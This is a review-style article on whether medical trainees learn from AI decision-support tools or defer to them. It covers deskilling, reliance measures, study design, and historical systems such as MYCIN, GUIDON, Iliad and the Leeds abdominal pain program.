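# Clinical decision-support tools in training and reflective practice: do trainees learn from AI advice or defer to it?

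## Decision-support tools, clinical trainees and the question of learning or deference

A clinical decision-support tool is software that gives a health worker advice about a particular patient. Suppose a radiology resident, a qualified doctor still training in the specialty, opens a chest scan on which such a tool has drawn a box around a pale spot in the lung. The resident may report a possible tumour after comparing the spot with nearby blood vessels and deciding that its edge is too irregular for a vessel, or may report one simply because the box is there. If the box is right, the report and the patient's follow-up are the same in both cases, and nobody reading the report could tell how the resident reached the conclusion. The difference becomes apparent later, when a scan has no box or has one in the wrong place.

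Clinicians defer to a tool when they adopt its advice in place of their own judgement, whether or not the advice is right. Deference matters most for trainees, including students, residents, fellows and newly hired clinicians, because they are still acquiring the skill. In The Straits Times' *AI made me a better doctor. It may be making doctors-in-training worse* (2026), the physician Rachael Bedard describes using AI all the time in practice but worrying about its effect on students and residents. Bedard is confident about knowing what doctors do, and uses the software to help keep up with a growing body of facts, but a trainee may lack both kinds of knowledge.

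Diagnostic errors give hospitals a good reason to want the tools anyway. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, cites an estimate that about 5% of US outpatients, some 12 million adults, experience a diagnostic error each year.

### What the tools take in and what they show

The oldest kind of decision-support tool is the rule-based program. It applies if-then rules written by experts to structured entries in the patient's record, such as age, current drugs or a laboratory value, and shows the clinician an alert, a reminder or a score. Eric Poon, chief health information officer at Duke Health, gives a very simple example in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), a prompt to order a mammogram for women over 40. Online calculators that turn a few entered findings into a risk score work in much the same way. Because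 people wrote the rules, a trainee can in principle look up why an alert appeared.

An image detector analyses a picture, such as a mammogram or CT scan, or live video from a colonoscope. Its developers train a neural network on many images in which experts have identified the abnormalities, and the network then scores regions of new images by their likeness to those examples. The clinician sees a box, a coloured patch or a percentage. Detectors that mark suspected abnormalities are called computer-aided detection (CADe) software. During a colonoscopy, the software draws a box around a possible polyp while the doctor is still moving the instrument. The box shows where the possible polyp is, but usually not why the software marked it. Sánchez notes that image models can rely on spurious shortcuts in their training data, so a box can be correct for a bad reason.

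Language-model assistants take in text, usually a typed question or a short summary of the patient, and return text, such as a list of possible diagnoses, a drug dose or a plan with references. Some clinicians use general chatbots such as ChatGPT. Others use OpenEvidence, a chatbot for clinicians that draws on journals including *JAMA* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The answer depends on what the user types, so the model never receives a finding that the trainee missed at the bedside or thought too minor to mention. The assistants also sometimes confabulate, producing fluent statements with no basis in fact.

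These differences affect what trainees can learn. With a detector, the trainee's task is mostly perceptual, and involves knowing where to look and what an early cancer looks like. With a language-model assistant, the task is open-ended, because it involves turning a patient's story into a set of competing explanations. A resident can check a detector's doubtful mark against the image, but checking a plausible paragraph from a chatbot takes knowledge that the resident may have been using the chatbot to get.

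### How clinical judgement forms

The dominant account of diagnostic reasoning is dual-process theory. In Sánchez's summary, a fast mode recognises patterns while a slow mode forms and tests hypotheses, and expertise consists in moving between the two. Much of the knowledge behind the fast mode takes the form of illness scripts, which are compact mental summaries of who tends to get a disease, what goes wrong in the body and how it presents. A script for a clot in the lung might link a recent operation, a clot that travels up from the leg, and sudden breathlessness with pain on breathing in. An experienced doctor who meets that combination thinks of a clot at once and then looks for whatever doesn't fit. A student may know all those facts but still hold them as separate items, and working memory has room for only about four items at a time.

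Sánchez reviews evidence that gaps in knowledge contribute to diagnostic failure about as much as biased shortcuts do, and that efforts aimed only at removing bias have had inconsistent results. Trainees therefore need knowledge of many cases as well as the habit of slowing down and thinking carefully.

*AI-Induced Deskilling in Medicine* (Natali, Marconi and colleagues) describes how novices gain expertise by working through progressively harder cases under supervision, with more autonomy at each stage. *Health Professional Students' Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence During Clinical Placements* (Kotzki, Massonnet Turner and colleagues, 2026) describes French placements, which typically last two to ten weeks. Students in the early years mainly observe and do basic tasks. Those near the end of their training take an active part in care and write documentation, and a licensed professional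 validates the key steps.

In each case, a resident drafts a report, a senior radiologist reads the same scan, and the resident finds out what the draft missed. The correction is useful largely because the resident had already committed to an answer.

Supervisors are busy, and a resident may wait days to hear about a missed fracture, or never hear about it. A decision-support tool could improve this. Nan Liu of Duke-NUS Medical School in Singapore, interviewed in *Charting a Course for AI in Medical Education* (Cottingham, 2026), points out that AI can offer students far more cases than any single hospital sees, immediate feedback, and material adjusted to each student's level.

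The same tool could also let trainees skip their own attempt at a diagnosis. Simar Bajaj, a medical student and journalist at Stanford, and Joseph Sakran, a trauma surgeon at Johns Hopkins, made this argument in an August 2026 *Guardian* article, which 凤凰网's *专家警示医学生过度依赖AI* (2026) reported in Chinese. When a supervisor told trainees to list the possible diagnoses, they used to struggle, produce an incomplete list and learn from the omissions, sometimes with embarrassment. Now they can ask OpenEvidence and get a nearly perfect list, including possibilities they had not thought of.

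How much is lost depends on what the trainee does next. A trainee who copies the list into the notes has skipped the exercise, but one who works out why each entry is there, and which question to the patient would rule it out, has done much of the work in a different order. Laurah Turner, who directs AI in education at the University of Cincinnati's medical school, makes a similar distinction in Cottingham's article between AI that substitutes for mental effort, which erodes skill, and AI that demands effort, which may build it. Turner bases this partly on anecdotes from the college's own teaching, and the claim needs testing on trainees working without the tool.

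### Deskilling, never-skilling and errors of reliance

Writers on the subject use several similar words for what can go wrong, and the words call for different remedies.

*Deskilling* is losing a skill one already had. For example, an endoscopist who used to find small polyps reliably works with detection software for a year, then misses more of them when the software is down.

*Never-skilling* is failing to acquire a skill because the tool did the work during training. A resident who has only ever read chest scans with the tool's boxes switched on cannot pick out a small nodule without them. Natali and colleagues call a closely related process "upskilling inhibition", the loss of opportunities to acquire a skill. Refresher practice might restore the endoscopist's lost skill, but the resident would be learning to find nodules for the first time.

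*Mis-skilling* is learning the tool's errors as if they were correct practice. For example, a student might read a wrong antibiotic dose in a chatbot's answer, memorise it and prescribe it to later patients. Unlike the other two, this can happen to somebody who studies hard.

Not everyone thinks losing a skill is serious. Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and executive at the MetroHealth System whom Tanner quotes, once worried that younger surgeons trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open an abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he says, the technology has improved so much that surgeons can handle many of those complications without opening the patient up. The analogy is partly fair, since doctors don't need to preserve every old skill. It is weaker for diagnosis, where the skill at risk is often the one a doctor needs to notice that the software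 is wrong. This objection would no longer apply if the tools became reliable enough not to need that check.

Researchers have been slow to settle these questions. The 22 publications in the systematic part of Natali and colleagues' review are interview studies, essays, opinion pieces and reviews. Some describe over-reliance as a cause of deskilling, others as a result of it.

Two further terms describe errors in a single decision, which experts can make as well as novices. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow automated advice despite contrary evidence, or to miss what the tool fails to flag. For example, an emergency department resident sends home a patient with a visible wrist fracture because the software did not mark it on the X-ray. *Under-reliance* is rejecting correct advice that would have corrected one's own error. For example, a resident dismisses an early tumour as a blood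 vessel even though the software marked it.

Deference overlaps with automation bias but is not identical to it. A resident who accepts correct advice from the tool without thinking has deferred, but has not made a mistake or harmed the patient. Under-reliance also matters for teaching, because a course that taught trainees only to distrust software would cause it.

### Help at work, teaching, and review of past cases

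The same piece of software can serve three purposes, and whether deference is a problem depends on which one the trainee has in mind.

When used during clinical work, the tool gives advice on a patient who needs a decision now. The aim is the best decision for that patient, so if the tool is usually better than the trainee, accepting its advice may be the responsible thing to do. When used for teaching, the tool presents practice cases or comments on the trainee's attempts. A practice case is useful only for what the trainee learns from it, so a trainee who gets the right answer by accepting the advice has wasted the case. Andy Qiao, a medical student at New York University, told Cottingham about using AI tools in this second way, to practise interviewing in a simulated setting before starting on the psychiatric wards.

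The tool can also prompt trainees to review past work. A resident might compare last month's reports with the detector's marks and reopen every case where they disagree. At Cincinnati, faculty were upset to find ChatGPT's prose in students' reflective assignments, so Turner adapted an AI coach to lead students through the reflection step by step.

Trainees seem to use the tools mostly for help with clinical work. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, an interview study of general practice trainees in Germany, the most common use was generating possible diagnoses in unclear cases, followed by questions about drugs and quick reference. The trainees mentioned support for learning only occasionally. Any learning would then be mostly a by-product of clinical work.

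### How many clinicians and trainees use them

The fullest recent figures for practising doctors come from the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, which surveyed 1,692 US physicians in January and February 2026. Of those who answered the question on use, 72% used at least one AI application in their practice, up from 48% in 2024. The association's headline figure of 81% also includes doctors who were unsure which applications their practice offered. Much of this use is for paperwork. More physicians used AI to summarise research and standards of care (39%) than to assist with diagnosis (17%). According to 凤凰网, Bajaj and Sakran put the share of US doctors using OpenEvidence alone at about two-thirds, but that number comes from internal data, not a survey with a stated sample.

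British general practitioners (GPs) reported less use. *General practitioners’ adoption of generative artificial intelligence in clinical practice* surveyed 1,005 GPs in January 2025 and found that a quarter used generative AI in clinical work. Of those users, 27% (about 7% of the whole sample) had it suggest diagnoses. *Over 1 in 4 GPs use AI at work*, in Clinical Services Journal, reported on a larger poll by the Nuffield Trust and the Royal College of General Practitioners, in which 28% of over 2,100 respondents used AI tools.

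The best sample of residents comes from Japan. In *Current Landscape of Generative AI Use as a Search Engine*, Miwa, Okamoto and colleagues (2026) attached a questionnaire to a national training examination in January 2025, and about a third of the examinees completed it. Of the 2,850 respondents they analysed, 39.4% used generative AI as a search engine in clinical work. Only 13% of these users made it their main source for possible diagnoses, while 54% still relied mainly on textbooks. When a question came up, 68% of users said they relied on self-study instead of seeking an attending physician's advice, compared with 58% of non-users. The survey cannot show whether generative AI replaced conversations with attending physicians or whether residents who already worked alone were quicker to adopt it.

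Smaller surveys found heavier use. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Training Gap* (Vozzi, Sibilla and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 173 Italian neurology residents in mid-2025. About 41% used AI tools at least weekly in practice, 16% never did, and half said they often or always went to AI instead of textbooks. *Resident resource use in clinical settings* (Aronoff and Mueller, 2026) asked residents at the University at Buffalo to list the resources they used daily or weekly, but only 39 replied. OpenEvidence appeared on 59% of the lists, behind the reference work UpToDate at 90% and ahead of MDCalc, a clinical calculator, at 44%.

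Kotzki and colleagues surveyed students in five health professions at one French university between July and September 2025. Of the 388 respondents, mostly in nursing, 52.6% had used generative AI on clinical placement, including 33 of the 69 medical students. Over half of the Ontario medical students in *Perceptions and Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Medical Students* used generative AI at least weekly, though not only for clinical work.

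These trainee figures are uncertain. Response rates were 12.7% in Italy, 8.8% in Buffalo and 8.5% in France, and people who already use AI are probably more likely to answer a questionnaire about it. But the Japanese, Italian, Buffalo and French answers all date from 2025, and use among American doctors rose by half between the medical association's last two surveys, so current use may well be higher. The surveys also cover chatbots much more than image detectors, which hospitals install for everyone and residents may have to use.

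Clinicians worry more about trainees losing skills to AI than about losing their own. In the American Medical Association survey, 70% of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that AI would cause current students and residents to lose skills, while 28% had that level of concern about their own skills. Most of the French students also saw risks, with 85% seeing skill erosion as a risk and 91% seeing dependency as one.

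## How studies separate learning from assistance

Surveys can show how many people use a tool and what worries them about it, but it takes an experiment to show whether trainees learn from it. Most experiments with AI advice don't measure learning. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviews 45 studies, whose outcomes were clinicians' attitudes to AI, their acceptance of its recommendations and their performance while using it. An *assistance effect* is the difference a tool makes while it is in use, as when a resident reads scans better with it. A *learning effect* is the difference that earlier use makes to later unaided performance on new cases.

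Psychologists make a similar distinction between performance and learning. A student who crams the night before an exam may perform well and remember little a month later. In *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI*, Yan, Greiff and colleagues (2025) criticise a meta-analysis of 69 studies that aimed to measure the effect of ChatGPT and similar tools on "student learning". The meta-analysis reported a gain in academic performance of about 0.7 standard deviations, which they think probably reflects success on the task at hand.

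Medical education research also often conflates assistance with learning. *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Education*, a scoping review, cites an experiment in which trainees reading brain MRI scans reached the correct diagnosis 55% of the time with AI and 30% without it, and treats the gap as a sign of educational potential. But the gap shows the effect of assistance and doesn't measure how well those trainees would later read scans alone.

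### The basic experiment

To measure learning, researchers first test trainees without the tool, then randomly assign them to practise with or without it. Everyone then takes an unaided test on new cases, and another some weeks later.

*Artificial intelligence-assisted training for proximal caries diagnosis by undergraduate dental students* (Alkattan, Alreshaid and colleagues, 2026) followed most of this plan. In the trial, 82 Saudi dental students judged the depth of tooth decay on 20 X-rays. Four weeks later, the same instructor gave each group a one-hour session on the same 20 practice X-rays, and one group also saw coloured markings from Second Opinion, Pearl's commercial detector. The next day, all students read 20 new X-rays without the software.

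Random allocation makes the groups similar on average, including in ways nobody measured. New cases matter because a student who remembers that a particular X-ray had a cavity may not have learned to recognise cavities. A delay before testing lets temporary effects fade. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of selected motor learning principles* distinguishes a retention test, given after a rest of hours or days, from a transfer test, in which learners apply the skill in a changed situation. For a radiology resident, a transfer test might use scans from another hospital's machine.

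Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, included a delayed test, though their 211 participants were undergraduates rather than clinical trainees. Each had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Students in half the rooms were given ChatGPT running GPT-4o, and those in the other rooms were not allowed to use AI. Graders rated the AI group's essays 0.34 standard deviations higher, but ChatGPT may have written parts of them, so that gain could reflect assistance rather than learning. On an unaided test immediately afterwards, the AI group scored 7.2 percentage points above the 56.3% scored by the group without AI. A week later, it scored 3.9 points above that group's 50.0%. These two test gaps measure how much students learned from having access to AI, not necessarily from using it,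 since about 30% of those who could use it chose not to.

### The two effects as differences between groups

Both effects are differences between average scores:

*Assistance effect* = accuracy with the tool on − accuracy with the tool off

*Learning effect* = later unaided accuracy after practice with the tool − later unaided accuracy after practice without it

To measure the assistance effect, a study should compare people who have the same history of practice and read equally difficult cases, so that only the tool differs. To measure the learning effect, it must give everyone the same later test, so that only their earlier practice differs.

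Many assistance studies have each reader interpret cases both with and without AI. In *Improving pediatric hip fracture detection using deep learning*, five physicians read 82 X-rays unaided and read them again with AI four weeks later. Because the aided session always came second, any benefit from familiarity with the task or the images would count as a benefit of the AI. *A multicenter study of artificial intelligence-aided software*, on prostate cancer, avoided this with a crossover, in which readers had AI for half their cases in the first session and for the other half in the second.

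The size of a learning effect also depends on what the comparison group did. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) sets out a protocol for people who use AI to check factual claims, and its hypothetical example also applies to medicine. Suppose people later working without AI are 70% accurate if they practiced with it, 70% if they practiced without it, and 60% if they had no extra practice. The learning effect is then zero compared with ordinary practice and 10 percentage points compared with no extra practice. For residents, ordinary practice is usually the relevant comparison, since they would still be reading scans without the tool.

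### Why before-and-after comparisons fall short

A hospital could run a simpler study by testing its residents, giving them the detector for a year and testing them again without it. The change in scores would not show what the detector did, as Bierer, Beck Dallaghan and colleagues (2025) explain in *Moving Beyond Simplistic Research Design in Health Professions Education*. Residents improve over a year of training anyway, and the department may have started a new teaching programme in the same months. Scores may also rise because residents have taken the test before or because the second test is easier.

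Without a comparison group, the faster times in the dental trial could have been mistaken for a benefit of AI. Students who trained with the software took 17.2 minutes over the first test and 12.8 over the second, but the conventionally taught students also got faster, from 19.8 minutes to 15.8. The fall was 4.4 minutes in the software group and 4.0 in the other, so nearly all of the software group's improvement would probably have happened without the software.

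Evidence of harm has the same problem. Trattner notes that in a colonoscopy study, unaided detection fell after the introduction of AI, but the study could not separate the effect of AI from other changes over time.

Researchers often use a single group because they have little choice. In *Changes in research competency of public health personnel*, a study of a Thai training programme, the organisations would not release extra staff to serve as a comparison group. A single-group study can describe how much people changed, but it does not establish what caused the change.

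### Measuring reliance on right and wrong advice

Average accuracy can also conceal how a trainee uses the tool. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, propose two measures, for which participants give an answer, see the advice and then answer again. Without the first answer, nobody could tell whether a trainee who agrees with the tool has followed it or had already reached the same conclusion. Schemmer and colleagues leave out cases where the first answer and the advice agree, for the same reason. They calculate:

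*Relative AI reliance (RAIR)* = wrong first answers corrected ÷ wrong first answers that met right advice

*Relative self-reliance (RSR)* = right first answers kept ÷ right first answers that met wrong advice

Relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR) each range from 0 to 100%. Rejecting correct advice lowers RAIR, and accepting incorrect advice lowers RSR. A trainee who accepts all advice scores 100% on RAIR and 0% on RSR.

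In an invented example, a trainee reads 200 scans and at first gets 120 right. The tool's advice is right for 80% of the scans the trainee got right and 80% of those the trainee got wrong. When the trainee and the tool agree, the trainee keeps the original answer.

| First answer | Advice | Cases | Right after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 96 | 96 |
| Right | Wrong | 24 | 12 |
| Wrong | Right | 64 | 48 |
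| Wrong | Wrong | 16 | 0 |
| Total | | 200 | 156 |

Accuracy rises from 60% to 78%. Trainees correct 48 of the 64 wrong judgements for which the advice was right (RAIR 75%), but they keep only 12 of the 24 correct judgements for which the advice was wrong (RSR 50%). The other 12 patients get a wrong reading that the trainee alone would have got right.

The tool alone is right in 160 cases, or 80%. A trainee who accepted all its advice would have scored slightly better than the trainee in the example, and one who could always tell good advice from bad would have reached 92%. The trainee in the example can sometimes tell the difference, switching in 75% of disagreements when the advice is right and in 50% when it is wrong. If those rates were equal, the switching would be unrelated to the quality of the advice.

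It is not yet known whether the trainee learned anything, because the trainee gave all 200 final answers with the advice in view. The trainee may have studied each of the 48 corrections and may now recognise the finding, or may have just accepted them. To find out, researchers would need to test two similar groups on new cases without advice, after one group had practised with advice and the other had read the same scans without it.

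Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people online to spot fake hotel reviews with advice from a text classifier. The classifier was 86% accurate overall, but the researchers picked reviews so that it was wrong on half of them. Participants who saw only the advice corrected just 30% of their wrong answers when the advice was right (RAIR) and kept 72% of their right answers when it was wrong (RSR). Their accuracy fell slightly after the advice, from 55.5% to 53.9%. A second group also saw the words that had influenced the classifier. Its RAIR was higher, at 39%, and its RSR was similar, at 69%.

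Explanations do not always work so well. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations with examples had higher RAIR than those whose explanations only pointed to features of the case, but lower RSR than those given no explanation. A researcher who reported only RAIR would have recommended the examples and missed the lower RSR.

These measures depend on recording a person's answer before they see the AI's advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance, and 20 of them used a multi-step procedure. In hospitals, the detector's box is often on the screen from the start, so there is no first answer to record. Making people commit to an answer first may also change how they treat the advice.

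### Common faults

Many studies collect a large number of readings from few participants. Five physicians who each read 82 X-rays in a session produce 410 readings, but these are not independent, because an unusually skilled physician is likely to do better on all 82. An analysis that treats every reading as independent will make the result look more certain than it is. Joslyn, Faulkner and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists*, criticise a study of animal X-rays for this error. In that study, 11 radiologists and 50 cases yielded over 16,000 findings, which the researchers analysed with a test meant for independent observations.

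Singh, Gunda and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, pooled studies of lung-nodule detection and warn that their confidence intervals are probably too narrow, because the same readers read the same scans with and without AI and the original papers did not report the data needed to adjust for this. Training experiments can be very small. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology education*, describe a randomised trial of ultrasound training that split 12 residents into three groups, so one strong resident could noticeably raise a group's average.

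Scores can rise without any learning if the second test contains easier cases, such as more obvious tumours. Alkattan and colleagues compared the depths of decay in their two tests and found no significant difference. Trattner suggests rotating the sets, so that one trainee's first test is another's last. The answer key can also bias the results. When the six experts in the dental trial disagreed about an X-ray, they consulted the same software that one group would train with, which could make the key favour that group. The experts made the final decision themselves, so any bias is probably small.

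Sometimes one group gets more practice than the other. Contractor and Reyes note that students in many experiments choose how long to work, which mixes the effect of AI with the effect of time spent, so they gave both groups the same time limit. Researchers can reasonably match groups on time or on number of cases, but the two comparisons measure different things if the tool lets a resident read more scans in an hour. The groups also need the same feedback, because learning the right answer after each case is an advantage with or without AI.

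Tests can also be too easy or too hard to reveal a difference. If both groups score 98%, even a very good teaching tool has almost no room to raise scores (a ceiling effect), and if everyone is guessing, the test cannot detect modest gains (a floor effect). Small samples can also hide a difference. In the dental trial, the confidence interval for the difference in final scores ran from nearly 5 points in favour of conventional teaching to just over 5 in favour of AI, on a 60-point scale. That is too wide to show that the two methods work equally well. Trattner recommends deciding in advance how small a difference would be unimportant, and calling two methods equivalent only if the whole interval falls within that margin.

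Some studies ask trainees how much they have improved instead of testing them. Li and colleagues found that most reported outcomes of courses teaching radiology trainees about AI were self-rated confidence or satisfaction. These ratings can be wrong. Contractor and Reyes asked students in the AI group how much AI had changed their test scores, and students in the other group how much it would have changed theirs. The AI group's estimates were close to the measured effect, but the other group overestimated it.

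The most common omission in training studies may be a delayed test. Testing the next day, as in the dental trial, can favour the wrong method, because easy practice often leads to better scores at first, while harder practice leads to better retention. Longer delays are feasible with busy doctors. Dai, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Training on contrast-enhanced ultrasound LI-RADS classification for resident radiologists*, tested 45 residents before a course that did not involve AI, immediately after it and again three months later. But some participants may not return for a later test. In a fact-checking study that Trattner describes, 474 of 552 came back after about eight days. If weaker trainees drop out of one group more than the other, the groups are no longer comparable, even though the researchers assigned them at random.

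## Teaching from a diagnostic program's own knowledge

The diagnostic programs of the 1970s to 1990s stored medical knowledge as written rules or as tables of how often each symptom occurs in each disease. People could read both, so it seemed natural to use them as teaching material. Researchers tried to teach with these programs, and some tested what students could do without the program's help afterward.

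### GUIDON and the rules of MYCIN

MYCIN, a Stanford University program of the 1970s, advised doctors on the likely cause of a serious infection and on which antibiotics to give. It had about 450 rules, each linking a set of findings to a conclusion. It worked backwards from a possible conclusion, looking up the rules that could support it and prompting the doctor for the findings those rules required.

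William Clancey, then a graduate student at Stanford, built GUIDON to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules. Clancey (1979) describes a program that could discuss a case, generate teaching material from the rules, and build and check a model of what the student knew. MYCIN first solved the case and recorded which rules applied. The student then read a short description of the patient and asked for more information, such as a laboratory result, and GUIDON compared each question with the findings that the relevant rules used. When the student proposed a cause, GUIDON searched for rules that led from the findings so far to that cause, and revised its estimate of which rules the student knew.

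A separate set of teaching rules determined how GUIDON responded. It might give a hint, present a rule the student seemed to have missed, or interrupt with a question to check whether a correct answer was a guess. According to *Use of MYCIN's Rules for Tutoring*, older teaching programs had combined medical content and teaching method in one branching script. GUIDON kept them separate, so its developers could try the same teaching method on a different subject.

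MYCIN's rules turned out to be the weak point. One of them excluded the antibiotic tetracycline for young children, and in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) recalls writing an essay in 1975 about why such a simple rule was so hard to understand. The rule didn't include the reason for avoiding the drug, which is that tetracycline binds to calcium in growing teeth and can stain them permanently. A student who memorised the rule could avoid the drug correctly without knowing how to weigh a stained tooth against a dangerous infection with few other treatments.

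In *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, Clancey argues that MYCIN's rules left out three kinds of knowledge: the underlying medical reasons (support), the relations between diseases and findings (structure), and the plan behind the order of questions (strategy). One meningitis rule, for example, checked that the patient was over 17 before it checked for alcoholism. The age check was there to stop the program from asking whether a small child was an alcoholic. MYCIN gave good advice without any explanation of that purpose, but a student might reasonably have concluded that turning 17 changes the risk of infection.

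The order in which MYCIN worked was also a poor model for students. It went through the causes it had rules for. In *From GUIDON to NEOMYCIN and HERACLES in Twenty Short Lessons*, Clancey considers this approach unrealistic for medical diagnosis in general. Doctors usually form a few hypotheses from the first complaint, group them and look for findings that distinguish between them.

The redesigned program, NEOMYCIN, contained that strategy in a form GUIDON could teach. In *NEOMYCIN*, Clancey and Letsinger describe how they reorganised and extended MYCIN's knowledge and wrote the diagnostic strategy as "meta-rules", general instructions that mention no particular disease. A meta-rule might direct the program to look for a finding that distinguishes two competing hypotheses. A teaching program could then recognise a student's question as a sensible attempt to do this, even if MYCIN would have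 asked something else.

Clancey's work explains how a program can diagnose correctly and still teach badly. But he based it on an analysis of rules and dialogues, so it gives no estimate of how much students learned.

### Iliad and its simulated patients

A controlled trial at the University of Utah did measure learning. The university's Iliad program covered about 470 diagnoses in internal medicine, and doctors could consult it about real patients. It also had a simulation mode for students. *Iliad Training Enhances Medical Students' Diagnostic Skills* (Lincoln, Turner and colleagues, 1991) tested this mode. The program displayed a simulated patient's main complaint, and the student asked questions, requested examination findings and ordered tests. At each step, the student had to name the most likely diagnosis and the one they were investigating. Iliad could show the current probabilities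 of the competing diagnoses and which missing finding would be most informative for its cost. A separate test mode worked the same way but without feedback or these aids.

All 100 third-year students on a six-week hospital placement in spring 1990 took part. The researchers randomly assigned them to practise on common conditions, such as heart attacks, or uncommon ones, such as Addison's disease, a failure of the adrenal glands. Each week the students did a practice case and a test case. Some test cases had the same diagnosis as the previous week's practice case, but the patient had a different age, sex and initial complaint. The others had a diagnosis the student had not practised.

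Students got 10.9% of final diagnoses wrong for uncommon diseases they had practised and 21.7% for those they had not. Students who had practised the disease also collected more of the evidence needed to confirm the diagnosis. For common diseases, the error rates were 6.0% with practice and 6.2% without. Students may already have known those diseases well, or the cases may have been too easy to show a difference.

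The gap for uncommon diseases is a learning effect, since the aids were off and a week had usually passed, but it is narrow. A student who had seen Addison's disease the week before may simply have remembered to consider it, and the benefit appeared only in the second half of the experiment. Students' scores on one case were also a poor predictor of their scores on another, which Lincoln and colleagues interpreted as a sign that diagnostic skill is specific to the disease. The comparison group practised on other diseases in Iliad, so the trial cannot show that the program taught better than an hour with a textbook or a senior doctor would have. The main statistical test also did not directly compare the two percentages, because it set the 21.7% against the average of the other three groups, not the 10.9% alone.

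An earlier version of the Utah team's program was overconfident because it treated related findings, such as fever and chills, as independent evidence, in effect counting the same clue twice. The developers worried that this would teach trainees to settle on a diagnosis too early, a case of mis-skilling, so they grouped related findings to reduce the problem.

Medical schools also used two other diagnostic programs, mostly as reference works. QMR (Quick Medical Reference), from the University of Pittsburgh, covered roughly 600 diseases, and DXplain, from Massachusetts General Hospital, covered about 2,000. Students could enter a patient's findings, get a ranked list of diagnoses and see which findings supported each one. They could also look up a disease and read its typical features.

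### The Leeds abdominal pain program

The most extensive trials took place in British hospitals, with junior doctors and real patients. At the University of Leeds, Tim de Dombal and colleagues built a program to diagnose the cause of sudden abdominal pain, which can be appendicitis or something that clears up without treatment. The doctor filled in a form with about 36 items, including where the pain was, how it had started and where the abdomen was tender. The doctor or an assistant typed the answers into a computer, which listed possible diagnoses with a probability for each.

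The program calculated these with Bayes' theorem, using records of earlier patients:

*Probability of a disease, given the findings* ∝ how common the disease is × how often each finding occurs in that disease

In an invented example with only two possible diagnoses, 25% of patients have appendicitis and 75% have non-specific pain, which has no cause that doctors can find. Tenderness in the lower right abdomen occurs in 80% of the appendicitis patients and 20% of the others. For a patient with this tenderness, the products are 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.20 for appendicitis and 0.75 × 0.20 = 0.15 for non-specific pain, so the probability of appendicitis is 0.20 ÷ (0.20 + 0.15), or 57%. If the pain also began near the navel and moved, which happens in 60% of appendicitis patients and 10% of the others, the probability rises to 89%.

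In a 1971 study that Hasman later discussed in a commentary, the Leeds team first tested the program on 304 patients. Its most probable diagnosis was right in 91.8% of cases, against 79.6% for the most senior clinician who saw each patient. The clinicians did not see the program's output while treating these patients, so the result does not show how it would have affected their diagnoses.

In *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain*, Adams, Chan and colleagues (1986) compared a baseline period with a later period in which doctors had the forms and a small computer. The study covered 16,737 patients in eight centres. The first doctor to see the patient, usually a junior, made the correct diagnosis in 45.6% of cases at baseline and 65.3% in the later period. Among patients with appendicitis, the share whose appendix had burst before surgery fell from 23.7% to 11.5%.

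These large improvements are not evidence of learning, because the doctors had the form and often the computer's output when they made the later diagnoses. Some of the gain may also have come from getting doctors to write down a diagnosis at all. The study counted a missing diagnosis as an error, and the share of cases with no diagnosis fell from 14% to 2%. Wrong diagnoses also became less common, so the drop in missing diagnoses cannot explain all of the gain.

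### The form, the feedback and the prediction

Four of the centres divided 112 doctors into groups to try to separate the effects of the package's parts. Initial accuracy rose from 45.7% at baseline to 56.7% with forms alone, and to 64.8% with forms and encouragement to use the computer. When doctors also received feedback on their own performance, every hospital averaged at least 68%. On these figures, the forms produced about half the gain, and Adams and colleagues estimated that forms and computers contributed about equally.

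Liu, Wyatt and colleagues (2006), in *Systematic reviews of clinical decision tools for acute abdominal pain*, were not convinced by the combined results. The centres had used different protocols and designs, which in their view made this eight separate studies. They found only one trial that met their standard for measuring the effect on patients and clinical decisions. In that trial, John Wellwood and colleagues at Whipps Cross Hospital in London randomly assigned 40 junior doctors to four kinds of support:

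| Support | Doctors | Patients | Appendicitis recognised by the first doctor | Patients admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 1,610 | 28.4% | 42.8% |
| Form | 8 | 1,598 | 42.4% | 38.2% |
| Form and program | 12 | 986 | 47.9% | 38.5% |
| Form, program and monthly feedback | 8 | 999 | 45.6% | 34.2% |

Only 324 patients had appendicitis, so the differences in recognising it could be due to chance. The differences in admissions were clearer. The form reduced admissions by nearly five percentage points, the program's output made no further difference, and the group with monthly feedback had the lowest admission rate. However, doctors with the computer saw its output before making their diagnosis in only 39% of cases. The trial is therefore better evidence of the effect of installing the program in a busy department than of what its predictions could do if doctors always saw them.

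Graham Sutton, a critic of these systems, thought the computer's predictions contributed little. His *Computer-Aided Diagnosis* (1989) attributes much of the benefit to structured data collection and some to feedback from audit, the regular review of doctors' results. His *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?* (1989) covered 6,962 cases at three Scottish hospitals and found that clinicians were right 65% of the time, while the accuracy of two versions of the software ranged from 48% to 62%. Doctors could hardly have improved by copying a program less accurate than they were. But one version did not cover gynaecological and urological causes of pain, and doctors often did not use the forms and computer, so the comparison may understate what a well-run system could do.

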